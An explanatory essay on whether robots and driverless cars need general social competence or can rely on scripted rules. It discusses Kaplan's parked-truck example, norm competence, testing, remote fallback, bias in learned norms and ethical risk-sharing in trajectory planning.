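# Do robots need general social competence, or are scripted behaviour rules enough?

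## The question and what the two sides mean

Delivery robots, driverless cars and other mobile machines work among people who already follow social norms, which are shared expectations about conduct. Some of these norms are also law, but many are not. For example, people step aside for a pushchair, wave a car through, and overlook a small breach of the rules when the reason is obvious. No rulebook lists all of these norms, and engineers and philosophers disagree about what a machine needs to cope with them. Some hold that it needs general social competence, the ability to act acceptably among people in situations its designers did not list. Others hold that scripted rules, instructions engineers write in advance to fix what the machine does in a specified type of situation, are enough, and safer. They add a safe default for cases that no instruction fits.

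### Kaplan's argument

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who taught the ethics of artificial intelligence at Stanford University, argued that robots need general social competence in a ten-minute talk for the website Big Think. The talk is undated but probably comes from 2015 or 2016. Big Think's profile of him, *Jerry Kaplan*, lists *Humans Need Not Apply*, published in August 2015, as his latest book, and IEET's repost of another of his talks, *The Ethics of A.I. on the Battlefield Are Less Clear-Cut*, is dated 7 June 2016, though neither page proves this. Either year is well before driverless taxis became a regular service, and before the language models that some robots now use to interpret what is in front of them.

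He argues that machines have begun to sense their surroundings and choose their own actions, and that their makers have less direct control over them than over older equipment. Many of these machines will act around people, who rely on courtesies so familiar that they hardly notice them. A machine has none of these courtesies unless somebody builds them in, and situations vary too much for designers to list what to do in each. He concludes that designers should build in "fairly general principles" that let the machine guide its own behaviour in line with what society expects.

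Kaplan gives three everyday cases that go wrong in different ways. In one, a delivery robot travels down a crowded pavement and everybody has to get out of its way. The robot might never touch anyone because people jump aside, so a designer who measured only collisions would miss the fault.

In another example, a driverless car pulls up at a crosswalk. A pedestrian would normally make eye contact with the driver and learn from a nod whether to cross. Without a driver, the pedestrian can't tell whether the car is doing the right thing, even if it is, and Kaplan asks how the car will signal.

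Suppose a delivery truck stops in front of a car on a two-lane street, and its driver walks off with a parcel. A human motorist would look around the truck, cross the double yellow line and drive on. This breaks a rule, but Kaplan calls it perfectly acceptable. A self-driving car programmed never to cross the line would wait until the delivery driver came back.

Other writers have described nearly the same scene. In *Ingenuity Derived from Self-Driving Cars*, Chris Gerdes (2024) used passing a stopped vehicle on a two-lane road as an example of a split-second human act that becomes far more complicated once algorithms are in control. An article in The Atlantic replaced the truck with a small branch poking onto a highway. A person would drift over the line and back, but the law-abiding car stops dead and the human drivers behind run into it. That version is more worrying because Kaplan's car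 only wastes time, whereas stopping for the branch looks cautious but causes a crash.

Kaplan calls this everyday conduct "ethics junior", by which he means making socially appropriate decisions. The name implies a scale that runs from good manners to life-and-death choices, and he wants engineering schools to teach all of it as one discipline of "computational ethics". He concedes that nobody had a good scheme for doing this, and says the books on the subject mostly point out the problems.

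Kaplan made the same case in a Wall Street Journal essay of 24 July 2015. He argued that obeying rules is not sufficient because breaking them is sometimes the right thing to do. For example, driving at the 55 mph limit can be dangerous when surrounding traffic averages 75 mph. Slivka (2015) wrote a letter to the editor, for which he proposed the title "Lame Robotic Strawmen", and later reprinted the essay in *The Robots May Become More Ethical Than Most of Us*.

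But another example in the essay gives some support to scripted rules. Kaplan's town limits downtown parking to two hours, to share out scarce spaces and keep customers moving through the shops. A self-parking car could move itself every two hours, all day, and obey the law while defeating its purpose. Kaplan finds it hard to see any general principle that would apply to every case, and he concludes that people will have to examine their rules and adjust them "on a case-by-case basis". He is discussing what the law should permit, not how to write a car's software, so the two examples do not directly contradict each other. But defenders of scripted rules would choose the same remedy.

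Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* sets out their position plainly. It proposes that developers program the car to follow the law, which generally means staying in its own right-of-way, and that driving regulators set up a special panel to rule on the hard cases developers send them. If people dislike the result, they can change the law. For the delivery truck, someone with authority would write down an exception, such as "a car may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when the oncoming lane is clear", and engineers could then test the car against it.

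So the truck example on its own does not prove that machines need general principles, because one more rule would deal with it. Kaplan's argument holds only if such exceptions keep coming faster than anyone can write them down, and if a machine without the right exception does real harm while it waits. Whether that is so depends partly on how these machines work.

### How a driverless car deals with a parked truck

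The traditional design splits driving into stages. In the first stage, perception, software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to find and label objects, in this case a truck, a person carrying a parcel and an oncoming car. Other software works out the car's own position, often using a detailed map. The prediction stage then estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. The truck will probably stay where it is, the person may step back into the road, and the oncoming car will arrive shortly. Finally, the planner chooses the car's next movements by comparing possible paths many times a second and sending the best one to the steering and brakes. Some newer designs merge several of these stages into one trained network.

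Social knowledge can enter at any stage, and it may matter before the planner has any options to compare. If the truck has stopped because it is last in a queue at a red light, pulling out to pass it would be rude and quite possibly dangerous. For a second or two, a queuing truck and a parked one look much alike, and a human driver tells them apart by small clues such as hazard lights, an open rear door or a man with a parcel. A car that misreads those clues will do the wrong thing even if its rule about double yellow lines is good.

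The planner works with two kinds of limit. A hard constraint is one it may never break. A soft cost is a penalty it weighs against other penalties and may accept. If "do not cross the double yellow line" is a hard constraint, the car waits behind the truck indefinitely. If it is a soft cost, the car can go round once the penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for crossing. The wording in the highway code is the same in both cases, so what the car does depends on how the engineer enters the rule.

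Three arrangements reduce the demands on the software. The operational design domain is the set of places and conditions in which a self-driving system is designed to work, such as certain mapped streets in one city when it isn't snowing heavily. A narrow domain leaves the company fewer situations to list, although pedestrians can still behave unexpectedly within it. The fallback is what the machine does when its software cannot choose an action, such as stopping or asking a person. Remote assistance is help that a person gives over a network when a driverless vehicle's software is uncertain. The person might look at the camera images, confirm that a truck ahead is parked, and approve a path around it, while the software still does the driving.

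Remote assistance complicates the debate because a car with scripted rules can draw on a human helper's general social competence. Getting help takes time, though, and the company has to pay staff and maintain a network connection. The arrangement works when the car is stuck behind a truck whose driver has gone to lunch, but not when it has just braked for a branch with traffic close behind, because the harm would come before anyone could answer the call.

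### The range of designs

"Scripted rules" and "general competence" are the two ends of a range. Plain scripted rules give the robot an instruction for each named situation, and an engineer can check that it follows each one. *Ranked rules* add an order of priority, so when two rules conflict the robot follows the higher one, as when a car leaves its lane to avoid hitting a pedestrian. In a third design, engineers turn general principles into numerical penalties for things the robot should do less, such as passing close to people, crossing a line or holding up traffic, and the planner picks the path with the smallest total penalty.

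A *learned policy* is behaviour that comes from training on examples or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. A car with a learned policy might pass parked trucks because the human drivers in its training data did so, and engineers may find it hard to say exactly when it will. Most recently, developers have tried models that reason in language. Such a model describes the scene in words ("the driver has left the truck and is carrying a parcel") and works out a suitable action from what it learned from human text.

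*The Robotic Moral Code*, a Spark Dialog podcast episode with guest Don Howard, describes the usual trade-off of rule-based designs, which is that top-down rules are easier to implement, but the people who write them cannot account for every dilemma the robot may meet. Kaplan never specified a mechanism. His "fairly general principles" seem closest to the cost-based design, but a learned policy or a language model could also meet his demand.

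Real systems mix these designs. A car may recognise pedestrians with a trained network, choose its path by adding up penalties for each option, treat avoiding collisions with people as a hard constraint, and follow a script when it pulls over. Asking which part overrides the others when they conflict, and what happens in a situation none of its designers anticipated, tells us more than asking whether the car "runs on rules".

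### Three claims that need separating

Writers on this subject often move between three claims without distinguishing them: that machines need social skill, that the skill must be general, and that it must include ethics. For example, the Stanford News headline *Stanford researchers teach human ethics to autonomous cars* refers to ethics, but the text beneath it describes experiments to translate "social behavior" into algorithms for the sake of vehicle safety and passenger comfort.

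The claim about social skill is the easiest to accept. A car at a crosswalk has to make its intentions clear to the person on the kerb, or the crossing does not work. But a script might manage that by having the car brake early, stop well short of the line and light a sign. The claim also does not require a machine to resemble a person internally. In Philosophy Talk's *The Social Lives of Robots*, one speaker objects that human social intelligence rests on empathy and on reading faces, and that even a newborn baby has more social skill than a robot. Josh Landy answers that socially intelligent robots will be very different from human beings. His answer seems good enough for a delivery robot on a pavement, where the test is how it moves among people.

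The two sides disagree mainly about how general a robot's social competence must be. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* takes the more demanding view, arguing that robots would predict people far better if they could infer mental states and appreciate social and moral norms, and that social interaction requires them to be "cognitively and behaviorally pliable". It has in mind robots that babysit toddlers and look after elderly parents. Those jobs are much wider than carrying parcels along six streets, and a person could reasonably hold that general competence is necessary for babysitting but not for parcel delivery.

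Social competence is also different from machine ethics, which is the attempt to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act. The best-known example in machine ethics is the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills fewer people. Kaplan moves from the crosswalk to the trolley problem within minutes, as if one led naturally to the other, but his own examples suggest that manners and ethics are separate problems. He imagines someone arriving at a cinema with few tickets left and finding sixteen robots ahead in the queue, each buying for an absent owner. Even if the robots kept their distance and never pushed, the person at the back would still have a complaint, because the owners are taking seats without giving up their own time. Kaplan also mentions anti-lock brakes, where a fixed engineering choice has moral consequences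 but involves no social skill.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The debate began with arguments. An argument can show that a conclusion does not follow, as with the inference from one parked truck to general principles, but it cannot show how often a car meets a situation that nobody listed. An engineering model, which calculates what a given design would do, shows which assumption or number the behaviour depends on, but the numbers have to come from another source.

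Simulation lets researchers put different designs through the same encounters thousands of times, including encounters too dangerous to stage on a street. Its weakness for this question is that simulated people react to a pushy robot as they were programmed or trained to, so a finding about courtesy is only as reliable as that programming or training. Experiments with real people can show whether they step aside for the robot, hesitate or trust it, though usually in short sessions where they know researchers are watching. Surveys are better suited to the ethical claim because they show what people say machines ought to do and whether they agree with one another, but they are weak evidence of how the same people would behave at a kerb.

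Only the record of machines in public use can show how often they meet situations the rules don't cover, and what the consequences of the fallback are. This record is also limited, because companies choose the streets and weather their vehicles drive in and hold much of the data. The vehicles also combine rules with trained networks and have remote staff on call, so a low crash rate alone does not show which of these is responsible.

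## Arguments for and against general social competence

### The argument from variety

Most defences of general social competence start from Kaplan's complaint that nobody can list every situation in advance. As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. Robots and driverless cars will meet people in situations where the acceptable thing to do depends on social norms.
2. Which norm applies depends on many features of the scene at once.
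3. Those features combine in more ways than any design team can list.
4. A machine that has only scripted rules acts acceptably only in the situations its designers listed.
5. So a machine that works among people needs some way of acting acceptably in situations its designers did not list.

A simple count shows why this argument is persuasive. Suppose an engineer describes each street scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the light is red, whether somebody is standing on the kerb, and whether that person is looking at the car. Each feature doubles the number of possible scenes, so 20 features give 2^20, or 1,048,576, scenes. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. Real streets have far more than 20 features that matter.

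But a rule can specify just one or two features of a scene. "Do not enter a crosswalk while a person is on it" depends on one feature, so it applies in half of the scenes (524,288), whatever the other 19 features are. The exception that would let the car pass the delivery truck depends on two features (the vehicle ahead is stationary and the oncoming lane is clear) and applies in 262,144. A few dozen short rules can therefore cover every scene in the count, and the premise that scripts work only in listed situations is false as stated.

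Writing a rule that covers a situation is easier than writing one that handles it correctly. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers points out that the more abstract a stored pattern is, the more situations it will match, and the worse it will be at separating good actions from bad ones in those situations. The exception for a stopped truck, for instance, also matches a truck queuing at a red light, so somebody has to write an exception to the exception. Rules can also conflict. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and an engineer has to consider what happens when both rules in a pair apply.

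How well scripted rules can work depends on how regular social norms are. If the right action changed arbitrarily from one situation to the next, no short rulebook could capture it, and no child could learn it. People do learn these norms, so there must be some pattern to them. It is uncertain whether engineers can write that pattern down. People may have it only as a skill, just as they can recognise a friend's face but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

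*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) reports that when people were asked what one ought to do in everyday settings such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one setting. This suggests that a handful of universal rules would not be enough. However, the paper describes the research as initial, and the question covered only things one should do, leaving out prohibitions such as "don't walk into people", which presumably hold almost everywhere. People who are shown a library will probably also mention whatever is special about libraries. The result also gives some support to scripted rules, because if norms are that specific, a robot that can detect that it is in a library may need only a short list of them.

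### Driving as a social activity

Barry Brown, a researcher in human-computer interaction at Stockholm University, argued in the magazine *Computer* that driving is a "complex social activity" as well as a mechanical one. Drivers infer from changes in another car's speed and direction what its driver wants, and even whether the driver is hesitant or selfish. A car can therefore move safely and still mislead the people around it. Unlike the ​previous argument, this one doesn't depend on the number of possible scenes.

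Car companies publish little of their own data, so Brown collected 93 videos, according to VICE's report on his article. Most showed Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, some showed similar systems from Volvo and Honda, and nine showed Google's self-driving cars. The cars mostly behaved well, but in one video a Tesla failed to recognise another motorist's polite gesture and cut them off. In another, a human driver mistook the safe gap between two automated cars at a red light for an invitation and tried to merge into it. In a third, a Google car at a four-way stop edged forward to show that it was about to go, but moved so little that the other driver didn't notice.

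People tend to upload footage of strange behaviour, so this collection can't show how often such mistakes happen. In most of the cars, a human driver was also still responsible. Some cases support Brown's argument better than others. The Google car already had a scripted courtesy and needed to edge forward further. One more rule, "close up the gap when traffic is stationary", would probably fix the red-light case. The missed gesture is the best evidence for general competence, because there is no fixed list of the ways drivers can be polite.

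Traffic law leaves much of how drivers should interact unspecified. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) observes that the law forbids a collision when a driver changes lanes in heavy traffic, but doesn't specify how drivers should compete or cooperate to open a gap. The paper adds that a car which rigidly waits three seconds at every stop sign may confuse the drivers behind it. It recommends that driverless cars' software take account of the norms human drivers follow, but not that the cars break the law. It also grants that a lot of driving, such as keeping to a lane on a highway or turning left on a protected green light, involves hardly any social interaction. So a company could avoid part of the problem by choosing where its cars drive.

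In a blog post from before 2020, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, described how pedestrians and drivers interact near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the narrow residential streets, a pedestrian who wants to cross steps partly into the road, lets the first car go by, and expects the second one to stop. When snow covers the pavements in winter, people walk in the road and expect drivers to be patient. A few blocks away in Central Square, people mostly keep to the marked crossings. They check that the driver has seen them before crossing, and sometimes they take pity on a driver who has waited a long time and wave the car through.

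A driverless car that can't send or read these signals would have to give way to everybody. Brooks thought such a car might sit at a Central Square crossing for hours, with human drivers stuck behind it. With no driver to shout at, residents would direct their anger at driverless cars in general and stop accepting them.

Brooks, however, expected companies to restrict the cars to places where manners matter less, rather than build cars with better manners. He predicted they would start with places such as parking garages without pedestrians and later add ride-hailing zones where people already obey the walk signals. His description of Cambridge supports the view that social skill is necessary, but his forecast supports the view that a narrow operational design domain is enough. The custom about the second car is even simple enough to script, if someone notices it and knows which streets it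 applies to.

### Trust, cases and stories

Kuipers argues that societies gain resources through cooperation, and that people cooperate only when they trust each other. Trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to them because you expect them to behave well, and social norms make that expectation reasonable. So if robots are to share our streets and homes, they have to follow our norms, or people will refuse to let them in.

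A supporter of scripted rules can accept all of this, because one of Kuipers's main examples of a norm that makes everyone better off is driving on the right, a very simple rule. To reach general competence, he further argues that social decisions are often urgent and the surroundings are "unboundedly complex", so the robot must go on learning. Rules have exceptions and unintended consequences, so he wants the robot to store its knowledge in richer forms as well.

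Kuipers's basic unit is a case, which has four parts: a situation, the action somebody took in it, the resulting situation, and a judgement of whether this was good or bad. A case from direct experience contains a great deal of detail, a story contains less, and a rule is a case with nearly all the detail removed. In his example about killing, these are a detailed memory of a particular fight that ended in a death, the story of Cain and Abel, and the commandment "Thou shalt not kill". When the robot meets a new situation, its software looks for the most similar cases and adapts what worked in them. Later, when there is more time, it evaluates the result and stores a new case.

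Kuipers also describes a ball that bounces into the street from between parked cars. A good driver slows down at once because a child may be running after it. An engineer could easily write a rule about balls, but a stored case might also help with a loose dog or a rolling scooter, which that rule would miss. The case would help only if the software judged the right things to be similar, which Kuipers lists among the open research problems.

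The argument from trust also has a gap, because people trust lifts without thinking that lifts understand social norms. Surden and Williams (2016), in *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*, use lifts as an example of a computer-controlled machine whose movements are easy to predict because it can move in very few ways. People can therefore also trust a machine because it is reliable within tight limits. A car on an open street can't have limits as tight as a lift's, but a slow delivery robot that keeps to one side of the pavement might come close. Trust can also be misplaced. Kuipers cites an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people trusted a robot in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning and giving bad advice.

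### What norm competence would involve

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, give the most detailed specification of the missing ability. Their 2014 paper, *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divides human moral competence into four components: norms and the language for discussing them, moral thought and feeling, moral decision and action, and moral communication. They later rearranged these components into five elements in *Learning How to Behave*. They call the part that concerns norms "norm competence". According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, this requires a robot to be aware of its community's norms, follow them, and rank them.

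Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context. Enough people in the community must follow it, and enough must demand that others follow it. In their coffee shop example, many people put milk in their coffee but nobody demands it, so this is only a common preference, whereas queuing is a norm because people do demand it of others. A robot that copied the majority would confuse common preferences with norms.

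They then suggest how to store norms in software. Each norm links an action to a context and has a strength between 0 and 1, where 0 means forbidden, 0.5 means optional and 1 means required. An interval around that number shows how uncertain the estimate is. When two norms conflict, the software adds up the penalties for the violations each action would involve and chooses the action with the lowest total. The penalty is larger for stronger norms and for longer violations. For example, a hospital robot that ought to keep quiet at night might see a patient about to trip over it. A spoken warning breaks a fairly weak norm for two seconds, whereas silence breaks a very strong one, so the robot speaks.

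This design is much closer to scripted rules than the phrase "general competence" suggests, because an engineer could open the file and read the norms. Scheutz and Thomas Arnold have argued elsewhere for this kind of explicit decision-making, which people can track. Kuipers objects that they underestimate how complex the world is and how much a robot has to learn. So people who want socially competent robots disagree about whether to write the norms out or let the robot learn them from cases.

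Malle and colleagues think the hard parts are recognising the context and learning the norms. Context includes the place, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the robot's own job. In 2019 they judged that artificial agents couldn't yet recognise the relations that define a context. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark that places an AI agent as a newcomer among simulated agents with a norm of their own, suggests that learning the norm is still a weak point. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks, but current models did considerably worse on the benchmark's measure of normative competence. When the researchers told another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the norm, its score on that measure rose to 90.7%. This result is encouraging for written rules, but it doesn't help where nobody on the design team knows the norm.

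### Can anyone test it, predict it or answer for it?

Engineers who favour scripted rules usually argue first that rules are easier to test. If the rule is that a car stops two metres before an occupied crosswalk, a tester can set up a crosswalk and measure where the car stops. It's much less clear how to test whether a robot "behaves acceptably in situations we haven't thought of".

If a tester draws scenes at random and a machine handles n in a row without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that a machine fails in fewer than one scene in 10,000, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 successes in a row. Somebody has to decide whether the behaviour in each scene was acceptable, and observers won't always agree. The sample must also resemble the streets where the machine will work, including their rare events. If the company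 retrains the software, it can't assume that the old result still holds.

Supporters of general competence can reply that society already accepts this situation with human drivers, whose driving test lasts less than an hour and covers a tiny fraction of what they will meet. This reply is weak because the examiner can assume that the candidate has spent at least sixteen years learning how to behave around other people, which nobody can assume about a machine. A better reply is that scripted rules are easy to test only one at a time. The complete car, with dozens of interacting rules and a trained network that decides what counts as a pedestrian, needs the same large random sample. Scripts still have the advantage of making the fault easier to find when a test goes wrong.

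Pedestrians may also find driverless cars harder to predict than ordinary ones. Surden and Williams argue that people avoid many accidents by guessing what others are about to do. This relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, partly from what we would think ourselves. That ability may fail when a car has no driver. Surden and Williams explore how the law might push manufacturers towards more predictable designs.

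This criticism applies at least as strongly to scripted rules. Engineers can predict a scripted car because they have read the script, but a pedestrian hasn't. If the car does something no human driver would do, such as waiting indefinitely behind a parked truck, the pedestrian isn't helped by the fact that it is following a rule. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers who follow informal norms are easier for others to recognise and predict. A car that follows those norms might therefore be harder for its makers to predict but easier for everyone else. Which kind of predictability matters more depends on whether one is approving the car for sale or crossing the road in front of it.

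Scripted rules can also make blame easier to assign. When one causes harm, an investigator can find the rule and perhaps the person who approved it, whereas a learned policy may contain no identifiable rule. Kuipers accepts that a robot must be able to explain its decisions, and he thinks that rules and cases lend themselves to explanation, but he admits that the concepts inside deep neural networks are difficult to make explicit. A legislature can solve part of this problem by making the company answerable for what its car does, regardless of the design. That would settle who pays the victim, but it wouldn't help engineers work out what to fix.

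### Is a narrow domain with a fallback enough?

The most practical objection is that machines may not need general competence, because scripted rules are enough in a narrow operational design domain with a fallback and remote assistance. Some advocates of norm competence partly accept this. Malle and colleagues say that a robot in a nursing home, or one that clears tables in a cafeteria, would recognise its context more easily because it has fewer to choose from. They suggest that the robot could ask a person for clarification when its current goal matches none of its duties.

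One reply is that a small area can still contain a lot of social variety. Brooks's two neighbourhoods are a few blocks apart but have different customs for crossing the road. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of research on robots that move among people, notes that conventions such as queuing vary with culture, setting and individual factors such as age. A company that limits its robots to certain streets still can't control who they meet there.

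Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a situation its script doesn't cover once every 10,000 miles, and that the fleet drives 2 million miles a week. Cars in the fleet will then stop 200 times a week, or about 29 times a day.

If a remote helper can clear each of the 200 weekly stops in five minutes, the total is about 17 hours of work, less than half of one person's job. On these figures, paying somebody to answer the calls looks cheap and is surely easier than developing robots with general social competence.

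However, an average doesn't show how the stops are spread out. A power cut that turns off the traffic lights, or a marathon that closes half the streets, could produce a month's worth of stops in one afternoon, when the helpers are least able to keep up. Some stops are also dangerous, like the one for the branch on the highway. If only one stop in a hundred were dangerous, the fleet would still have two dangerous stops a week, or about a hundred a year. The total also grows with the fleet, so a company that drives ten times as far has to make its rules ten times as complete to stay at 200 stops a week.

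The sum also leaves out the most important cases, in which the software fails to detect that it needs the fallback. If a car mistakes the last truck in a queue for a parked one, its rule for parked vehicles seems to fit, so it will pull out and overtake instead of stopping or calling an operator. Remote staff can't help with a mistake that the software never flags. A general system can also make confident mistakes, so this is a reason to improve scene recognition under either approach.

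The fallback reply seems right for slow machines in quiet places, where stopping delays a few people by a few seconds. It gets weaker as speed and traffic increase. Even stopping takes some social judgement, since a car that stops across the entrance to a fire station could block a fire engine.

### Whose manners does the machine learn?

A machine that learns manners from people will also learn their bad manners. Human drivers speed, and Wang and colleagues describe drivers who cross a solid white line to pass a car waiting to turn left. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm helps a little, because under it speeding, however common, isn't a norm unless people demand it of each other. A machine that tracks demands as well as habits could therefore leave speeding out.

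Prejudice is harder to filter out, because a community can demand it as well as practise it. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, criticise the assumption that following norms is the same as behaving well. Their seven troubles include bias towards one group's customs, tyranny of the majority, and outdated norms. In one example, a western European company asks service-industry experts which norms its robot receptionist should follow. The experts mention that visitors normally take off scarves and sunglasses indoors. The robot politely asks all visitors to take theirs off, and a Muslim woman who covers herself for religious reasons has good grounds to feel insulted.

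They also warn about paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. A robot that ignores any command containing a swear word imposes someone else's standard of politeness on its owner. Swearing at a machine harms nobody, so on a liberal view it is the owner's business.

Coggins and Steinert aim these criticisms at robots that follow norms, but the receptionist robot's manners were effectively scripted. A group of people drew up a catalogue, and the company programmed it in. Replacing learning with scripts would give a robot the biases of the people who write the rules instead of those of the people in the training data. Scripts do have one clear advantage, because an outsider can read them, object to the line about scarves and have it removed. With a learned policy, somebody would have to think of testing for the same bias to find it.

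Defenders of learning can best reply by combining it with fixed limits. For example, a company could let its robot learn how close to stand to people but forbid it to vary the distance by race or religion. This seems sensible, but defenders who accept it give up the idea that general competence is sufficient, because somebody has to write down what the robot must never learn.

### Vague principles and easy targets

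Nearly everyone would accept the principle "be considerate", but it gives little guidance. Brooks imagines parents who send an empty driverless car to the front of the school pick-up queue, so that their children get home first while other parents wait in person. The car would have to go to be considerate to its owners, but stay at home to be considerate to the other parents. Somebody has to interpret the principle before the car can act on it, so a critic may reasonably ask what advantage the principle has over a rule.

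One answer is that a robot could use Kuipers's stored cases for interpretation, much as a court decides what counts as "reasonable" by comparing a new dispute with old ones. Scripted rules need interpretation too. For the rule "Pass a stationary vehicle when the oncoming lane is clear", an engineer has to decide how long a vehicle must stand still to count as stationary, and how far away an oncoming car must be for the lane to count as clear. Those are smaller decisions than what counts as considerate, and the engineer can set a number for each and test it. The difference is one of degree, but it is large and favours the script.

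The last criticism is that people will take advantage of a polite machine. Brooks expects pedestrians to tease driverless cars by pretending to step off the kerb. He mentions a manufacturer that made its test cars look like ordinary models so that other drivers wouldn't cut them off. Brown warns that a car that always slows down to avoid a collision could encourage others to cut in, and so make a collision more likely.

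The weakness comes from pedestrians' incentives. Suppose that stepping out in front of a car saves a pedestrian time worth t, and that with probability p the car fails to stop and does harm H. A selfish pedestrian steps out when t is greater than pH. With a human driver, p is small but H is enormous, so most people wait. If everybody knows that driverless cars always brake, p is close to zero and a selfish pedestrian will nearly always step out.

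That calculation doesn't include courtesy. The pedestrian exploits the certainty that the car will brake, and a scripted car with a hard constraint against hitting people gives him the same certainty. A car with more social skill might do better. It could distinguish a person about to cross from two neighbours chatting on the corner, or let a few people go and then edge forward firmly enough to claim its turn. But it couldn't threaten anyone, and as Brooks says, people won't accept a driverless car that retaliates. Beyond a certain point the remedy has to come from outside the car, such as a fine for people who deliberately block it.

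## Arguments for and against building ethics into self-driving cars

Even a perfectly polite self-driving car would have to divide risk among the people around it. For example, the more room it gives a cyclist when passing, the closer it gets to oncoming traffic. Building ethics into the car means deliberately deciding how its software should handle such trade-offs. Supporters say that engineers make these choices anyway and should make them openly. Critics reply that the debate is mostly about bizarre accidents, or that traffic law already provides the answers.

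### Moral choices in ordinary engineering

Kaplan argues that carmakers have been making moral choices for years without anyone noticing. His example is anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply many times a second to keep the wheels from locking and skidding. On certain surfaces, he says, a car with these brakes takes longer to stop than one that locks its wheels and spins. A driver who sees a child in the road might gladly let the car spin to stop sooner, but an engineer has already decided that the car will stay straight. The makers described the brakes as one more function, like turn signals, and the public never discussed the choice. Kaplan suspects that people would have felt differently if the makers had called the brakes artificial intelligence that imitates a professional driver.

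Kaplan is right that anti-lock brakes can lengthen a stop on loose gravel and deep snow, where a locked wheel pushes up a wedge of material that helps to stop the car. On a paved road, they usually stop a car in about the same distance or less, and the driver can still steer around the child in Kaplan's story. The story makes the brakes sound more sinister than they are. But on gravel the engineers did accept a longer stop in return for steering, which will save some people and hurt others. They did it with a fixed rule about wheel speed. Kaplan draws a different lesson, but this example shows that a machine can carry out a moral choice without general competence.

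### How a car divides risk

Normal driving involves the same kind of choice. Santa Clara University's *Can we program self-driving cars to make ethical decisions* gives the example of a large truck approaching. Human drivers often move over in case something goes wrong, but a car that is passing another vehicle can't move away from the truck without moving towards that vehicle.

In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches from the front. Its software estimates the expected harm to each person by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity.

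| | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Move over | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

An engineer who wants the smallest total will have the car hold its position, because 7 is less than 8, while one who wants to protect whoever is worst off will have it move over, because 4 is less than 6. If both positions are inside the lane and leave the cyclist the legal minimum space, traffic rules allow either one.

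Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned principles like these into working software. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user. It rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. It then picks the remaining path with the lowest combined penalty for risk, discomfort and delay.

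The harm estimate depends on mass, speed and the angle and area of impact, but not on anybody's age or gender. Mass matters because the lighter party undergoes most of the change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 1,500/1,590, or 94%, of the change in speed and the car undergoes 6%. A planner that counted only harm to its own passengers would therefore give such a collision very little weight.

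The risk penalty combines several principles, including the average risk to everyone and the inequality between them. In the cyclist example, holding position gives an average risk of 3.5 and a gap of 5, while moving over gives an average of 4 and no gap. If only these two principles counted, the car would hold its position only if the engineer weighted average risk more than ten times as heavily as inequality. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all their principles equally in their tests, but they don't recommend specific weights and want society to choose them.

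Their rule for the worst-off depends only on how bad a collision could be, while the one in the table also depends on how likely it is. Suppose the cyclist's 6 units come from a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 60, and that moving over exposes the oncoming driver to a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 80. (These chances are far too high for a real road, but they keep the sums simple.) If every other possible collision is milder, the worst possible harm is 60 when the car holds its position and 80 when it moves over. The car would therefore hold its position under their rule but move over under the table's, so two companies could both promise to protect the worst-off and sell cars that do opposite things.

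The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which might bring both people's risk close to zero. The limit on acceptable risk is meant to make the car wait in such cases, and Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car that stays behind a cyclist because overtaking is too dangerous. Somebody still has to set the limit, and a lower one protects cyclists but delays everybody else.

The study compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under the ethical planner, while those to the car were about the same. However, the total harm from simulated accidents to people outside the car was about equal under both planners, and there were few accidents. The results show that the software can shift estimated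 risk as intended, but not yet that it would prevent injuries.

Researchers are still looking for the right measure. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user, not only the automated car. The paper concedes that driving ethics is hard to define objectively, and therefore hard to measure and control.

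### Who would buy the less selfish car?

Kaplan thinks that leaving these choices to customers would go badly. He imagines being alone in his self-driving car when four people appear in front of it, and the car can save them only by driving off a bridge. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, the car should sacrifice him. "But I'm not buying that car," he says. He doesn't want people to choose a Ford over a Chevy because the Ford is more likely to save its owner, whatever happens to others.

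Kaplan's view changes when he imagines hailing a shared car instead of owning one. He then feels like a train passenger, who wouldn't expect a say in which track the train takes, and finds it more sensible for the car to serve society's average interest. But the four people on the bridge are in the same danger whoever owns the car. His change of mind suggests that his first reaction came from self-interest, which is a good reason not to let owners decide alone. Surveys have found a similar split between the cars people approve of and those they would ride in.

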